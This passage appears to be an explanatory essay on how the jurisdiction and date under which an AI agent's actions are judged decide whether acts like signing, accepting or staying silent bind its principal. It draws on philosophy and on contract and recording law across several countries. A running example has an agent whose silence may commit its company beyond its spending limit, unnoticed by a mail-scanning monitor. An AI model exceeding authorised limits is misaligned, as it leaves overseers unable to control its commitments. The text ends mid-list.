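# Whose conventions, and as of when? Jurisdiction, culture and time in the objectives of AI agents

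## How one action can count as different things

An AI agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. It sends messages, places orders and clicks buttons, and sometimes leaves a message unanswered. The principal usually states the agent's objective in ordinary words, such as "sign the lease" or "obtain a valid acceptance". Some of those words name things that exist only because of a body of rules. Whether a click counts as a signature, for example, depends on a statute or the custom of a trade, and statutes and customs differ between places and change over time.

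A convention system is a body of legal or social rules, held by a state, a trade or a community, that determines what an action counts as. An objective that uses words like "sign" or "accept" raises the question of which convention system defines them, and as of what date. In the second half of the twentieth century, philosophers developed most of the ideas needed to state this question, using examples such as chess, money and telephone calls.

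### Brute and institutional facts

In *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, Hindriks traces the central distinction to Elizabeth Anscombe and John Rawls. Anscombe noted in 1958 that describing someone as sending a bill presupposes the institution of buying and selling. That the person sent a piece of paper is, by comparison, a brute fact. Rawls had made a similar point in 1955, that nobody can steal a base unless the rules of baseball apply.

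John Searle developed this observation into a theory. He calls a fact brute if it holds whether or not any institution exists, and institutional if it holds only because people collectively accept rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, bills from a certain government printing office (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C). *What Is an Institution?* (Searle, 2007) defines an institution as any collectively accepted system of rules that lets people create institutional facts.

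He calls these rules constitutive and contrasts them with regulative rules, which govern behaviour that would be possible anyway. Etiquette may require a host to send invitations two weeks ahead, but a host could do that without the rule. Nobody could score a touchdown without the rules of American football. Similarly, a program can transmit a file under any legal system or none, but it can accept an offer only if some legal system defines acceptance.

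Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, compared a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, with a twenty-dollar bill, which buys things because people accept that it has the status of money. That status carries what he calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties and permissions. These powers are why a principal cares about the institutional description of an action. Sending a few kilobytes costs almost nothing, but the principal may owe a great deal if the message counts as an acceptance.

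Among the critics of Searle's theory, the sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that every rule both constitutes and regulates, so Searle had mistaken two aspects of rules for two types. Hindriks defends a modified version that separates the constitutive rule, which states what has to happen for something to gain a status, from the status rule, which states what the status then enables or forbids. For example, in some places a person comes to own land by being the first to claim it, while in many others the procedure is far more complex, but what an owner may do can be much the same in both. Similarly, in many instructions to agents, the principal knows what an acceptance would let it do but has never thought about what it takes to get one.

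The formula is also hard to apply when there is no obvious X. Searle claimed that there are no institutional facts without brute facts, and suggested that money can take the form of a blip on a computer disk. In an exchange with him, Smith replied that the blip cannot be used to buy anything. On Smith's view, it is a record that represents money, and some money has no physical form. Silence poses a similar difficulty, since an agent that sends nothing produces no item to serve as X. The simplest repair is to let X be a period of time, together with what did and did not happen in it. For example, a letter arrived on the 1st and the agent sent no reply by the 15th, which anyone with the mail log can check.

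### One act generating another

Alvin Goldman's 1970 account, which Hindriks summarises, describes how a person does one thing by doing another. A driver signals a turn by extending an arm out of the car window, because there is a rule that doing so while driving counts as signalling. Goldman called this conventional generation. He added that the result usually depends on circumstances as well. The person has to be driving, and a chess move gives checkmate only because of where the other pieces stand.

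An agent's action can count as several things in the same way. For example, an agent transmits a short text that, given the earlier messages, answers an offer. Under some contract law, that answer is an acceptance, which commits the agent's principal to pay. From a log of network traffic alone, an engineer can identify only the transmission. "Transmission" is a physical description of what the agent did, while "acceptance" and "commitment" are conventional descriptions. Under different rules, the same transmission could be just a step in continuing negotiations.

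In research on institutions for robots and software agents, *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) separates an abstract institution, with its roles, actions, objects and norms, from the physical setting, and connects the two through a mapping called grounding. In its football example, children in a meadow can use two trees as goalposts, and kicking the ball towards them can count as attacking. A team of robots can play under the same institution with other objects and movements. By design, one behaviour can count as several institutional actions.

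*Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions* (Cunha, Hübner and de Brito, 2021) describes how an agent designed for one institution can fail in another. Its example agent, Bob, has the goal of having a book and was programmed for a bookshop, where it gets the book through an action that counts as payment. Bob fails in a library because nothing there counts as payment. The paper proposes recording the purpose of each status, so that the agent can look up which local status serves "have a book" and which concrete action brings that status about. This helps an agent that has moved from one institution to another, but an agent in cross-border trade is more often in two at once, and a list of purposes alone does not determine which one governs.

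### Why the rules differ

Groups can settle on different rules without any of them being mistaken. David Lewis explained how in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. He started from coordination problems, in which each person does best by choosing what fits with everyone else's choices, and more than one combination of choices works. For example, some groups greet by shaking hands and others by bowing.

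Lewis's example comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where for years the telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes. If both parties then phone back, both hear a busy signal, and if both wait, the call doesn't resume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a version with payoffs, in which each party would rather the other paid for the second call. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

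| | B calls back | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A calls back** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A waits** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A calls back and B waits. A's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if A alone switched to waiting, and B's would drop from 2 to 0 if B alone switched to calling. Neither has a reason to switch, so this is an equilibrium. B calling and A waiting is also an equilibrium for the same reason, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which of the two will occur. Oberlin's residents settled on having the original caller phone back. Lewis remarks that a rule that the called party, or the older of the two, should call back might have worked almost as well.

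When a call in Oberlin was cut off, the resident who had been called did their part by sitting by the telephone and doing nothing. In a town where the person called was expected to call back, doing the same would have been a lapse.

Lewis's fuller definition makes the element of choice explicit. A regularity R is a convention in a population, for some recurring situation, when the members commonly know that the following hold:

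1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
3. People rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Each person wants universal conformity to R, provided that all the others, or all but one, conform.
5. Each person would likewise want universal conformity to some rival regularity R′ if nearly everyone followed that instead, where nobody can follow R and R′ at once.

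The fifth condition says that a convention could have been different, and conventions sometimes do change later. Lewis lists "Sweden before 1967" among the places where people drive on the left. The same act of keeping left on a Swedish road was correct in 1966 and dangerous in 1968.

Law and local practice can also classify the same situation differently at the same time. Lewis mentions a squatter who has exclusive use of the land he farms because his neighbours, by convention, leave it to him. He does not legally own it, and another claimant can have the police remove him.

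Philosophers have objected to most parts of the definition, and Tyler Burge's objection bears on how people write instructions. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, so people can follow a convention without knowing that it has alternatives. Similarly, a manager who has only ever worked under English law may write "acceptance" without knowing that its meaning depends on the jurisdiction.

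Searle objects that coordination does not explain institutions at all. Leaving the police aside, a driver keeps right because everyone else does, but a person who has made a promise has to keep it however many other people break theirs. He seems right that a duty does not follow from what most people do. This matters for contracts, because a firm may owe money under the kind of letter that other firms routinely ignore. But Lewis's account shows how a practice can give meaning to behaviour, even to waiting, without a legislature. An agent's dealings can fall under rules of both kinds, which is why convention systems include trade practice as well as law.

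### The missing index

Searle's "context C" covers two things that an agent's designer needs to keep apart: the circumstances of the act and the body of rules that applies to it. A notation with four places does this:

CountsAs(e, Y, s, t)

It means that the physical event e, together with its circumstances, counts as Y under the rules of convention system s at date t. The pair (s, t) is the index.

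The date has to be specified separately because systems of rules include rules for changing themselves. In his doctoral thesis, *Governing Governance*, King (2016) builds a formal framework on counts-as rules and describes legal change in the same form, so that a government's vote for a rule change counts as enacting it. He also shows that it can be hard to tell whether a change was lawful, because the change depends on facts about the social context, and changing the counts-as rules alters those facts.

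In this notation, "obtain a valid acceptance" means bringing about some event e such that CountsAs(e, acceptance, s, t). Until s and t are specified, no event can satisfy or violate this objective. The same email may be an acceptance under one country's law but not another's, or under this year's rules but not last year's. The word "valid" does not help, because validity also depends on which law applies.

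Prohibitions have the same gap. "Do not commit the company" requires that nothing the agent does or omits satisfies CountsAs(e, commitment, s, t). This is easier to achieve under rules by which very little counts as a commitment, whereas an agent trying to obtain an acceptance benefits from rules by which many things count as one. Whoever fills the gap can therefore make the objective easier or harder to meet without changing its wording.

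People easily confuse three questions here. One is how the rules of s treat e at t. Answering it takes research, and mistakes are easy to make even in familiar cases. Hindriks points out that Searle's stock example about dollar bills names the wrong body and should refer to the Federal Reserve.

Another question is which s and t apply. Research into German law will not show whether German law applies to the case. An agent that correctly states the German rule in a case that English law governs makes a wrong-index error. Its answer is wrong even though the rule exists and the agent reasons soundly from it.

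The remaining question is who is entitled to decide which s and t apply. The principal wrote the objective, but the other party to a deal never agreed to the principal's reading of it, and a court will apply its own rules whatever either of them intended. The answer may also depend on why someone is asking. A company can reasonably claim the final say on what it told its agent to do, but not on whether it owes somebody money.

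### A letter and no reply

An English company uses an AI agent to buy services. A US developer built the agent, and it runs on servers in Ireland. The company has instructed the agent not to commit to more than £10,000 without approval. The agent negotiates with a German provider, and nobody at the company approves anything. The provider then sends a letter "confirming" a contract for £40,000, and the agent does not reply.

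The log shows that the letter arrived and the agent did not reply. In the notation, e is this exchange and Y is a commitment by the company to pay £40,000. If CountsAs(e, Y, s, t) holds, the agent broke its instruction by doing nothing; otherwise, it kept within its limit. English and German law can differ on the legal effect of silence after such a letter, so the log alone is not enough to determine whether the agent broke its instruction.

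s could be England, where the company is, or Germany, where the provider is. It could also be an American state, whose law the developer might have had in mind when it trained the agent to handle contracts. Ireland is another candidate because the servers are there, though few people would think a contract's meaning should depend on the location of a server. Or s could be this line of business, where firms may have a settled practice about confirming letters that the provider took for granted and the agent had never encountered. t could be the day the company wrote the instruction, the day the letter arrived or the day, perhaps a year later, when an auditor opens the log.

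Giving the agent a physical rule, such as never to send a message that contains the words "we accept" and a figure above £10,000, would not have avoided this problem. The agent sent no mail, so it would have obeyed that rule too, and a monitor that scans outgoing mail would have raised no alarm.

When they later read the log, the provider will want to know whether it has a contract, the company whether its agent did as it was told, and the developer whether its product malfunctioned. They can agree on every line of the log and still disagree on these questions, because each may choose s and t differently.

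## Signatures, acceptance and disclosure: how the rules differ and change

The English company's agent left a letter unanswered, and whether that bound the company depends on whose law applies. The legal effect of a typed name, a posted letter, an emoji or a recorded call also depends on the applicable law. These rules differ between countries and can change from one year to the next within a country.

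### What counts as a signature

In 1677 the English Parliament passed the Statute of Frauds to stop people from proving invented contracts with lying witnesses. Section 4 barred lawsuits over certain promises, including guarantees of another person's debt and contracts for land, unless the defendant or the defendant's agent had signed a written note of the promise. Section 17 set a similar rule for sales of goods worth £10 or more. Parliament abolished the rule for goods in 1954, but the rule for guarantees is still in force.

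The statute does not define "signed", so judges have had to decide which modern acts count as signing. In *Golden Ocean v Salgaocar* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that a broker had signed a guarantee by typing his first name at the end of an email. In *Mehta v J Pereira Fernandes* (2006), a judge held that an email address software had put in a message's header was not a signature. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), a solicitor's email program added a footer with his name and details to every message, and the judge held that this was a signature, partly because somebody had chosen to set up the footer. Whoever writes the email template for an AI agent makes the same choice, perhaps without thinking of it as a legal choice.

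Most countries have since legislated for electronic signatures. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws, which countries can enact as they stand or adapt. Article 7 of the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which UNCITRAL (1996) published with a guide for legislators, sets two conditions for a data message to meet a signature requirement:

1. Some method identifies the person and indicates that the person approves the content.
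2. The method is as reliable as was appropriate for the message's purpose, in light of all the circumstances, including any agreement between the parties.

This is an example of functional equivalence, which means treating a new form of an act like the old one when it serves the same purposes. In a later paper, UNCITRAL called these the most widely used criteria for equating electronic and handwritten signatures. By UNCITRAL's count, 171 jurisdictions in 88 states have legislation based on or influenced by the model law.

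Under the second condition, somebody who plainly did sign could try to escape a contract by arguing that the signature method was not reliable enough. UNCITRAL's 2005 convention on electronic communications therefore also accepts any method that in fact identified the signer and showed the signer's intention.

US law has no general reliability test. The main provision of the E-SIGN Act of 2000, the U.S. Code's *General rule of validity* (2011), forbids courts to deny a signature legal effect solely because it is electronic. Any electronic sound, symbol or process counts as a signature if a person attaches it to a record and intends to sign. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 text for state legislatures, has nearly the same definition. Under the U.S. Code's *Exemption to preemption*, a state that enacts UETA in its official form can displace the federal rule for purposes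 of state law. Every state except New York has enacted some version of UETA.

The European Union grades signatures instead. Its eIDAS Regulation of 2014 has three levels:

- An electronic signature is any electronic data that a person attaches to other data and uses to sign. A typed name can be enough.
- An advanced signature also identifies the signer, reveals any later change to the document, and depends on data that the signer can keep under sole control with a high level of confidence.
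- A qualified signature is an advanced one that comes from a certified device and rests on a certificate from a supervised provider.

Courts cannot reject signatures at the lower two levels just because they are electronic, but only a qualified signature automatically has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The regulation also reserves signatures for natural persons, while companies use electronic seals. An AI agent can therefore at most apply a person's signature for them. It is doubtful whether that person still has sole control of the signing data once an agent can use it unsupervised.

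The regulation lets member states decide which form each type of transaction needs. In Germany, a private individual who guarantees a debt has to sign on paper, because section 766 of the Civil Code excludes the electronic form. The typed name that binds an English guarantor would not bind this one, and neither would a qualified electronic signature.

Rules on form also affect how an agent should carry out the instruction "sign the lease". Until the end of 2024, a German lease of business premises for more than a year needed written form to bind the parties for its full term. If they only exchanged emails, the lease was valid but ran for an indefinite period, and either side could give notice after the first year. For new leases since 1 January 2025, readable text that names its sender is enough to make the full term binding. An agent that agreed by email to a five-year office lease in December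 2024 therefore got a lease that either side could end early, while an agent that did so a month later got a binding five-year term.

Japan has relaxed its long-standing expectation that people stamp business and government documents with a personal or company seal. The law never required a seal on most contracts, although the Code of Civil Procedure presumes that a private document is genuine if it bears the person's signature or seal. In June 2020, when office workers were commuting during the pandemic to stamp paper, the government issued guidance that a contract is valid without a seal. A 2021 statute amended 48 others to remove requirements for seals or paper. Couples have been able to register a marriage without a seal since September 2021, but someone who sells land and files the transfer on paper still needs a registered seal.

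### Acts that still need a special form

Almost every electronic signature law has exceptions. Under the U.S. Code, E-SIGN's general rule does not cover wills, adoption, divorce and other family matters, or most of the Uniform Commercial Code apart from sales and leases of goods. It also excludes court documents and notices that water or heating will be cut off. Where an exception applies, other law determines whether paper is required, and some states, beginning with Nevada in 2001, allow electronic wills.

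In England, the Wills Act 1837 requires the person making a will to sign it or acknowledge the signature in the presence of two witnesses. In September 2020, during the pandemic, the government made an order extending "presence" to include a video link, backdated to 31 January 2020. The arrangement ended on 31 January 2024, so witnesses who watch a later signing by video cannot make the will valid.

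### When an acceptance takes effect

In *Adams v Lindsell* (1818), the Court of King's Bench held that a firm of wool dealers had broken a contract with a manufacturer by selling fleeces to somebody else. The dealers had written to the manufacturer on 2 September 1817, offering the fleeces and asking for an answer by post. They got the address wrong, so the letter arrived late, on the 5th. The manufacturer posted an acceptance that evening. On the 8th the dealers, having heard nothing, sold the fleeces, and the acceptance arrived the next day.

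English law developed the postal rule from this case, making an acceptance sent by post effective on posting. In *Household Fire Insurance v Grant* (1879), the Court of Appeal applied the rule to hold a man to a purchase of shares even though the letter accepting his application never arrived. But an offeror can exclude the rule, and in *Entores v Miles Far East* (1955) the Court of Appeal held that an acceptance by telex takes effect only on receipt.

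Under section 130 of the German Civil Code, a declaration to an absent person takes effect when it reaches that person, unless a withdrawal arrives first or at the same moment. An acceptance lost in the post therefore creates no contract. Japan's Civil Code made a contract effective when the acceptance was dispatched, until a reform that took effect on 1 April 2020 changed that moment to arrival.

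The 1980 UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) mixes the two approaches. Under Article 18, an acceptance takes effect when it reaches the offeror, but under Article 16 the offeror can no longer revoke the offer once the other side has sent its acceptance. A status table from UNCITRAL (2026), dated 1 September, lists Germany, Japan, Canada and China as parties. The United Kingdom has never joined, and the convention would not settle the dispute over the £40,000 letter anyway, because that contract was for services.

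An agent with the objective "obtain an acceptance before Friday" meets it at different times under these rules. Under the postal rule, the other side's letter may have met the deadline while it is still in a postbox, where the agent cannot see it. Under a receipt rule, the agent can check its own inbox to see whether the acceptance has arrived.

Who performs the act can also matter. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys an online membership. In China, the purchase's validity may depend on whether the guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel, while in Germany a legal representative may have to consent beforehand or approve afterwards. A seller's agent that counts completed checkouts would record a sale in all three places, regardless of these differences.

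### When silence counts

Paul Felthouse wanted to buy a horse from his nephew. After a misunderstanding about the price, he wrote that if he heard no more, he would consider the horse his for £30 15s. The nephew did not answer, though he told the auctioneer selling his farm stock to leave the horse out. The auctioneer sold it by mistake, and Felthouse sued him. In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), the court held that Felthouse had never owned the horse, because the nephew had not communicated acceptance and his uncle could not impose a sale on him by treating silence as acceptance.

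English courts recognise exceptions, for instance where earlier dealings give silence a meaning, but this is still the starting point. German law starts from the same point for ordinary people. Between businesses, however, German courts give effect to an old commercial custom, the *kaufmännisches Bestätigungsschreiben* or commercial letter of confirmation. If one business writes to confirm a deal and the other does not object, the contract has the content stated in the letter. The courts require the following:

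1. The recipient is a merchant or takes part in business on a similar scale, and the sender is also in business.
2. The two have negotiated, and the sender can reasonably believe that they reached an agreement.
3. The sender writes soon after the negotiations, and the letter presents the contract as already concluded.
4. The sender acts honestly, and the letter does not depart so far from what they discussed that the sender could not expect agreement.
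5. The letter reaches the recipient, who fails to object without undue delay. A few days is usually the most that courts allow.

Under these conditions, whether silence binds the English company depends on what its agent and the provider had already written, so an auditor needs the whole correspondence. If the agent was still haggling and had given no sign of agreeing, there was no agreement for the provider's letter to confirm, and silence would not bind the company under German law either. The same is true if the two had been discussing £9,000 and the letter said £40,000. But if the agent had written something like "that works for us" about the larger figure, its silence could bind the company to every term in the letter.

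The CISG also provides that silence does not "in itself" amount to acceptance, but it binds parties to certain trade usages. In 1992 a civil court in Basel relied on those usages in a dispute over textile fibres. It held a silent Swiss buyer to an Austrian seller's letter of confirmation because merchants in both countries knew the custom of treating silence as acceptance of such a letter. A business from a country without the custom would have had a better argument against being bound.

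### A thumbs-up in Saskatchewan

In March 2021, a grain buyer for South West Terminal in Saskatchewan texted a farmer, Chris Achter, a photograph of a contract for 86 tonnes of flax at C$17 a bushel and asked him to confirm it. Achter replied with a thumbs-up emoji. He never delivered the flax, and by the delivery date its price had risen to C$41 a bushel. South West Terminal sued his company. Achter argued that he had only acknowledged receiving the contract.

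One of the two issues in *South West Terminal v Achter* (2023) was whether an emoji reply to a texted contract counted as acceptance. The judge asked how a reasonable person who knew the parties' history would have understood the reply. In earlier deals, the buyer had texted contracts in the same way, and Achter had answered "ok", "yup" or "looks good" and then delivered. The judge therefore read the emoji as agreement.

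The other issue was whether the contract had been signed. Saskatchewan still had a descendant of section 17 of the Statute of Frauds, which required a signed note for sales of goods worth C$50 or more. The judge accepted that an emoji was an unusual way to sign, but held that it served the purposes of a signature. Achter's own phone number identified him, and the emoji showed that he approved the contract. Article 7 has the same two functions, and the Department of Justice Canada describes it as part of the basis for the country's uniform act on electronic commerce. The judge awarded about C$82,000 in damages.

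The province's Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024 by two to one. The dissenting judge disagreed about the signature, so the court divided over a requirement that England had abolished seventy years earlier. A court applying English law to the same texts would have had to decide only whether Achter had agreed.

The judge did not hold that a thumbs-up generally means acceptance, though an agent could easily learn that rule from this case. The emoji alone would probably not have bound a stranger. Also in 2024, the Higher Regional Court in Munich reached the opposite result with another emoji, finding that a Ferrari buyer had not consented to a late delivery by replying "Ups" with a grimacing face to news of the delay.

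### Recording a call

An instruction to "record calls where lawful" or "disclose only what you may lawfully disclose" raises the same problem. US federal law generally allows a person to record a phone call if one party consents, and that party can be the person recording. New York has the same rule. California requires everyone on the line to consent if the conversation is confidential, and makes secret recording a crime. Callers there can also sue for US$5,000 per violation.

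What counts as consent depends on convention. A company in California usually announces at the start of a call that it is recording. A caller who hears the announcement and stays on the line has, for practical purposes, consented without saying anything.

Section 201 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to record another person's private speech without authority, even for someone taking part in the conversation. It is also a crime to use such a recording or give a third party access to it. An agent that receives an audio file from a colleague in New York and plays it to a client may therefore need to know how and where the colleague made it.

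These rules have changed at short notice. Illinois required everyone on a call to consent to being recorded until 20 March 2014, when the state's Supreme Court struck the statute down as too broad. The legislature passed a narrower version on 30 December. For nine months in between, a person could secretly record a call in Illinois without breaking a state eavesdropping law.

AI products have made it less clear who counts as a party to a call. In *Ambriz v Google* (2025), people who had phoned several companies' customer service lines sued Google, whose software had monitored the calls and suggested answers to staff. Google argued that it was only a tool of the companies, which were parties to the calls. A federal judge in California let the case go ahead because the complaint alleged that Google was able to use the calls to improve its own models. Under that approach, whether a third party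 was listening can depend on the terms between a company and its supplier, even though the call sounds the same either way.

### Who acts when a machine acts

Even if a message counts as an acceptance, it must be attributable to someone. Section 14 of UETA addressed this early. As worded in the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions*, it allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. This removes one objection to machine-made contracts, but the section leaves the contract's terms to "the substantive law applicable to it" and does not indicate which state's or country's law that is.

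UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The law, published with a guide in UNCITRAL (2025), covers systems that can act without human review, including non-deterministic ones. Article 5 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did. Article 7 attributes a system's action according to the procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to take that action.

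According to the guide, a court identifies that person by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what the trade or the parties usually do. The company in the running example deployed the agent, set its spending limit and would have received the services. The developer in the United States did none of this, and the location of the Irish servers is not among the factors. A court would almost certainly attribute the agent's actions to the company.

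Under Article 7, it makes no difference that an outcome was unexpected. States that want to protect a surprised user can add an optional Article 8, which stops the other side from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. The £10,000 limit would therefore help the company only if the provider had reason to suspect that the limit existed.

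A Singapore case shows how much difference the optional rule in Article 8 could make. In 2017, after a fault on the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange, the firm B2C2's trading program sold ether to other customers of the platform at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the majority of the Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to do so. It looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or believed, and found that he had not known that buyers would trade at such prices by mistake. Article 8 would allow a court to ask what the seller ought to have known, so the buyers would have had a stronger case.

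The Model Law applies to "actions", which the guide takes to include communications and other outcomes of a decision-making process. None of its ten articles mentions silence, so a court could treat an agent's failure to answer as such an outcome, or decide that the agent had done nothing that could be attributed to anyone. Article 10 points towards liability, because using an automated system does not excuse a party from the legal consequences of failing to comply with a rule of law.

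Few countries, if any, have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's status table of September 2026 has no column for it, though this does not rule out enactments. UNCITRAL's (2026) report on the previous year lists six enactments of model laws by five countries, all on electronic commerce, electronic transferable records or cross-border insolvency. Its content may also enter national law through other texts. The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade includes automated contracting, as CILJ reports, and UNCITRAL put the topic on its list of future work in July 2026. For now, an agent's designer in most places has to rely on general contract law and older electronic commerce statutes.

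### Norms without a statute

An objective may also contain words such as "polite" or "appropriate", which no legislature defines. The best available evidence on how norms of politeness and appropriateness differ comes from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, described in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). More than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations. Respondents who saw a problem with a behaviour also said whether the main problem was that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or showed a lack of sense.

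The answers differ between societies, but the pattern changes from one behaviour to the next, so one society is not simply stricter than another. People who objected to kissing and flirting often called them vulgar, but people seldom said this about talking. Norms can also differ between societies that share a language. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia filled in the same Arabic questionnaire, but their average ratings differed. Respondents in more developed societies tended to distinguish more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios.

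Most of the respondents were university students. The researchers found that averages for students alone were almost identical to those for everyone, with a correlation of 0.98 across 54 societies. Because students dominate both sets of figures, this is weaker evidence than it seems that their views match those of other people. An agent that relied on these averages when writing to retired customers in one of these countries would be using mostly the opinions of university students.

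These norms also change. The survey team's earlier report, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), compared the new ratings with older ones and found that people had on the whole become more accepting. Older surveys covered fewer societies, so the evidence is better for differences between places than for change within them. Unlike a statute, such a norm has no date on which it takes effect. Acceptance is also a matter of degree, whereas a German guarantee either has the required form or lacks it. A joke in a business email can be acceptable to most recipients in a country and offensive to the rest.

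### The same act under different rules

In each row of the following table, the physical act stays the same and only the place or the date changes.

| Physical act | First system or date | Second system or date | Third system or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private individual types their name under an emailed guarantee | England: signed | Germany: void, because the law requires paper | Most US states: signed, if the person intended to sign and the parties agreed to deal electronically |
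| Two firms agree on a five-year office lease by email | Germany, December 2024: a lease that either side can end after the first year | Germany, January 2025: a binding five-year lease | England: no legal lease, because a term of more than three years needs a deed |
| Two witnesses watch the signing of a will by live video | England, 2023: validly witnessed | England, March 2024: not validly witnessed | |
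| A firm posts an acceptance that never arrives | England: a contract from the time of posting, unless the offer excluded this | Germany: no contract | Japan: a contract before April 2020, unless the offer set a deadline; none since |
| A firm does not answer a letter confirming a deal | England: generally no acceptance by silence | Germany: a contract on the letter's terms, if the conditions for confirmation letters hold | CISG, for goods: no acceptance by silence alone, but a trade usage can change this |
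| A farmer answers a texted flax contract with a thumbs-up, after similar earlier deals | Saskatchewan: an acceptance and a signature | England before June 1954: an acceptance would generally also have needed a signed note | England now: no signature needed, only agreement |
| A person records their own confidential call without telling the other party | New York: lawful | California: a crime | Germany: a crime, unless the person has some special authority |
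| A 16-year-old buys a paid online membership | China: may depend on the guardian's ratification | California: the minor may be able to cancel | Germany: may need a legal representative's consent or approval |

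## Following the law of the place the act affects

Courts regularly handle disputes with links to more than one country, and they use choice-of-law rules to decide which country's law applies. One view is that an agent's objective should borrow those rules when it doesn't specify a jurisdiction. "Acceptance" in an instruction would then mean acceptance under whichever law a court would apply to the act.

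"The law of the place the act affects" describes this view only roughly. Choice-of-law rules often depend on where a party lives or where a building stands, and they do not always select the law of the person who bears the consequences.

### Why use the law that governs the act

The English company set its £10,000 limit because it did not want to owe more than that without approval. Whether it owes £40,000 depends on the law a court would apply to the provider's letter. If the company read "commit" under English law and the court applied German law, the agent could stay within the limit as the company understood it and the company would still have to pay. Most principals who write "sign" or "accept" want the legal effect, which only the governing law can determine.

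The provider never saw the agent's instructions. It can look up the law on confirmation letters, but not another firm's private definition of "commitment". This favours using public rules, fixed before the dispute, to choose between German and English law. It does not by itself favour German law, since the company may have relied on English law in the same way.

Another argument for following the law is its legitimacy. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. They argue that the law of a republic is a more legitimate constraint on an agent than values its developer picked, because elected legislatures enact it and independent courts interpret it. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) adds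 that law has authoritative sources and procedures for settling disagreements, and is more precise than morality.

English and German law both have these advantages over a moral code. The argument from legitimacy is also weaker across borders, because the German legislature is accountable to people like the provider but not to the English company's directors, who have no vote in Germany. The best reply is that choice-of-law rules are themselves law. If the United Kingdom's own rules apply German law to a dispute, the company is subject to German law because its own state decided so.

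The remaining argument compares the agent with a human employee. *Law-Following AI* explains that under US agency law, an employee has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction. If software had no such limits, a principal could escape them by replacing the employee with software. In the article's example, a prison warden has a prisoner's medicine withheld, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages, but an "AI warden" is not a person who can be sued under the relevant statute.

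Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey research on using law to guide AI systems. One approach they describe is to hold a system to the rules that would apply if it were human, whether or not those rules apply to software. They find some support for this in recent California and New York statutes, which describe certain AI risks as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

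If a purchasing manager in England had ignored the provider's letter, a court would have used choice-of-law rules to find the law that determines the effect of the manager's silence. The company's decision to replace the manager with software is no reason to change the provider's rights.

### What the proposals leave open

Neither proposal settles which country's law an agent should follow. In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask which laws a law-following AI should be required to follow. They answer by ranking laws by importance. They say it matters much more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking, and that obeying literally every law may be too burdensome. The agenda does not discuss how to choose between legal systems, and its examples are American.

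The same agenda usefully suggests that an agent unsure whether an act is legal might predict what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this with what a US federal court does when it has to apply a state's law and the state's own decisions are inconclusive. The federal court predicts how that state's highest court would rule. An agent could do something similar with foreign law, but it would first have to know which court's ruling to predict.

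Kolt and colleagues treat jurisdiction directly. They suggest determining it by "established principles of conflict of laws", which is another name for choice of law. They list these candidates:

- the place where the system operates
- the location of its servers
- the location of its developer, deployer or user
- the location of the people its actions affect or are likely to affect

In the running example, the candidates include Ireland, an American state, England and Germany. Kolt and colleagues don't choose among them, and they leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to choose. They expect systems will in practice have to work out the jurisdiction for each decision from location data, information about the user or deployer, and any agreement that names a governing law. They also call for tests of whether systems can do this accurately.

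### How a court selects a law

In the United Kingdom, the main choice-of-law rules for contracts are in *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), known as Rome I. It began as EU law, and the UK kept it with small changes after leaving. EU countries other than Denmark still apply the original. A court works through the following steps:

1. **Classify the issue.** The court decides whether the question is about contract, property, injury or something else, because each has its own choice-of-law rules. Rome I covers contractual obligations in civil and commercial matters.
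2. **Find the connecting factor.** This is the fact that the rule uses to select a country, such as a party's residence or the location of a building.
3. **Select the law.** The court applies that country's ordinary rules. It ignores the country's own choice-of-law rules, which might send the question on to somewhere else.
4. **Check for overriding mandatory rules.** These are rules that a country considers crucial to its public interests and applies whatever law governs the contract.

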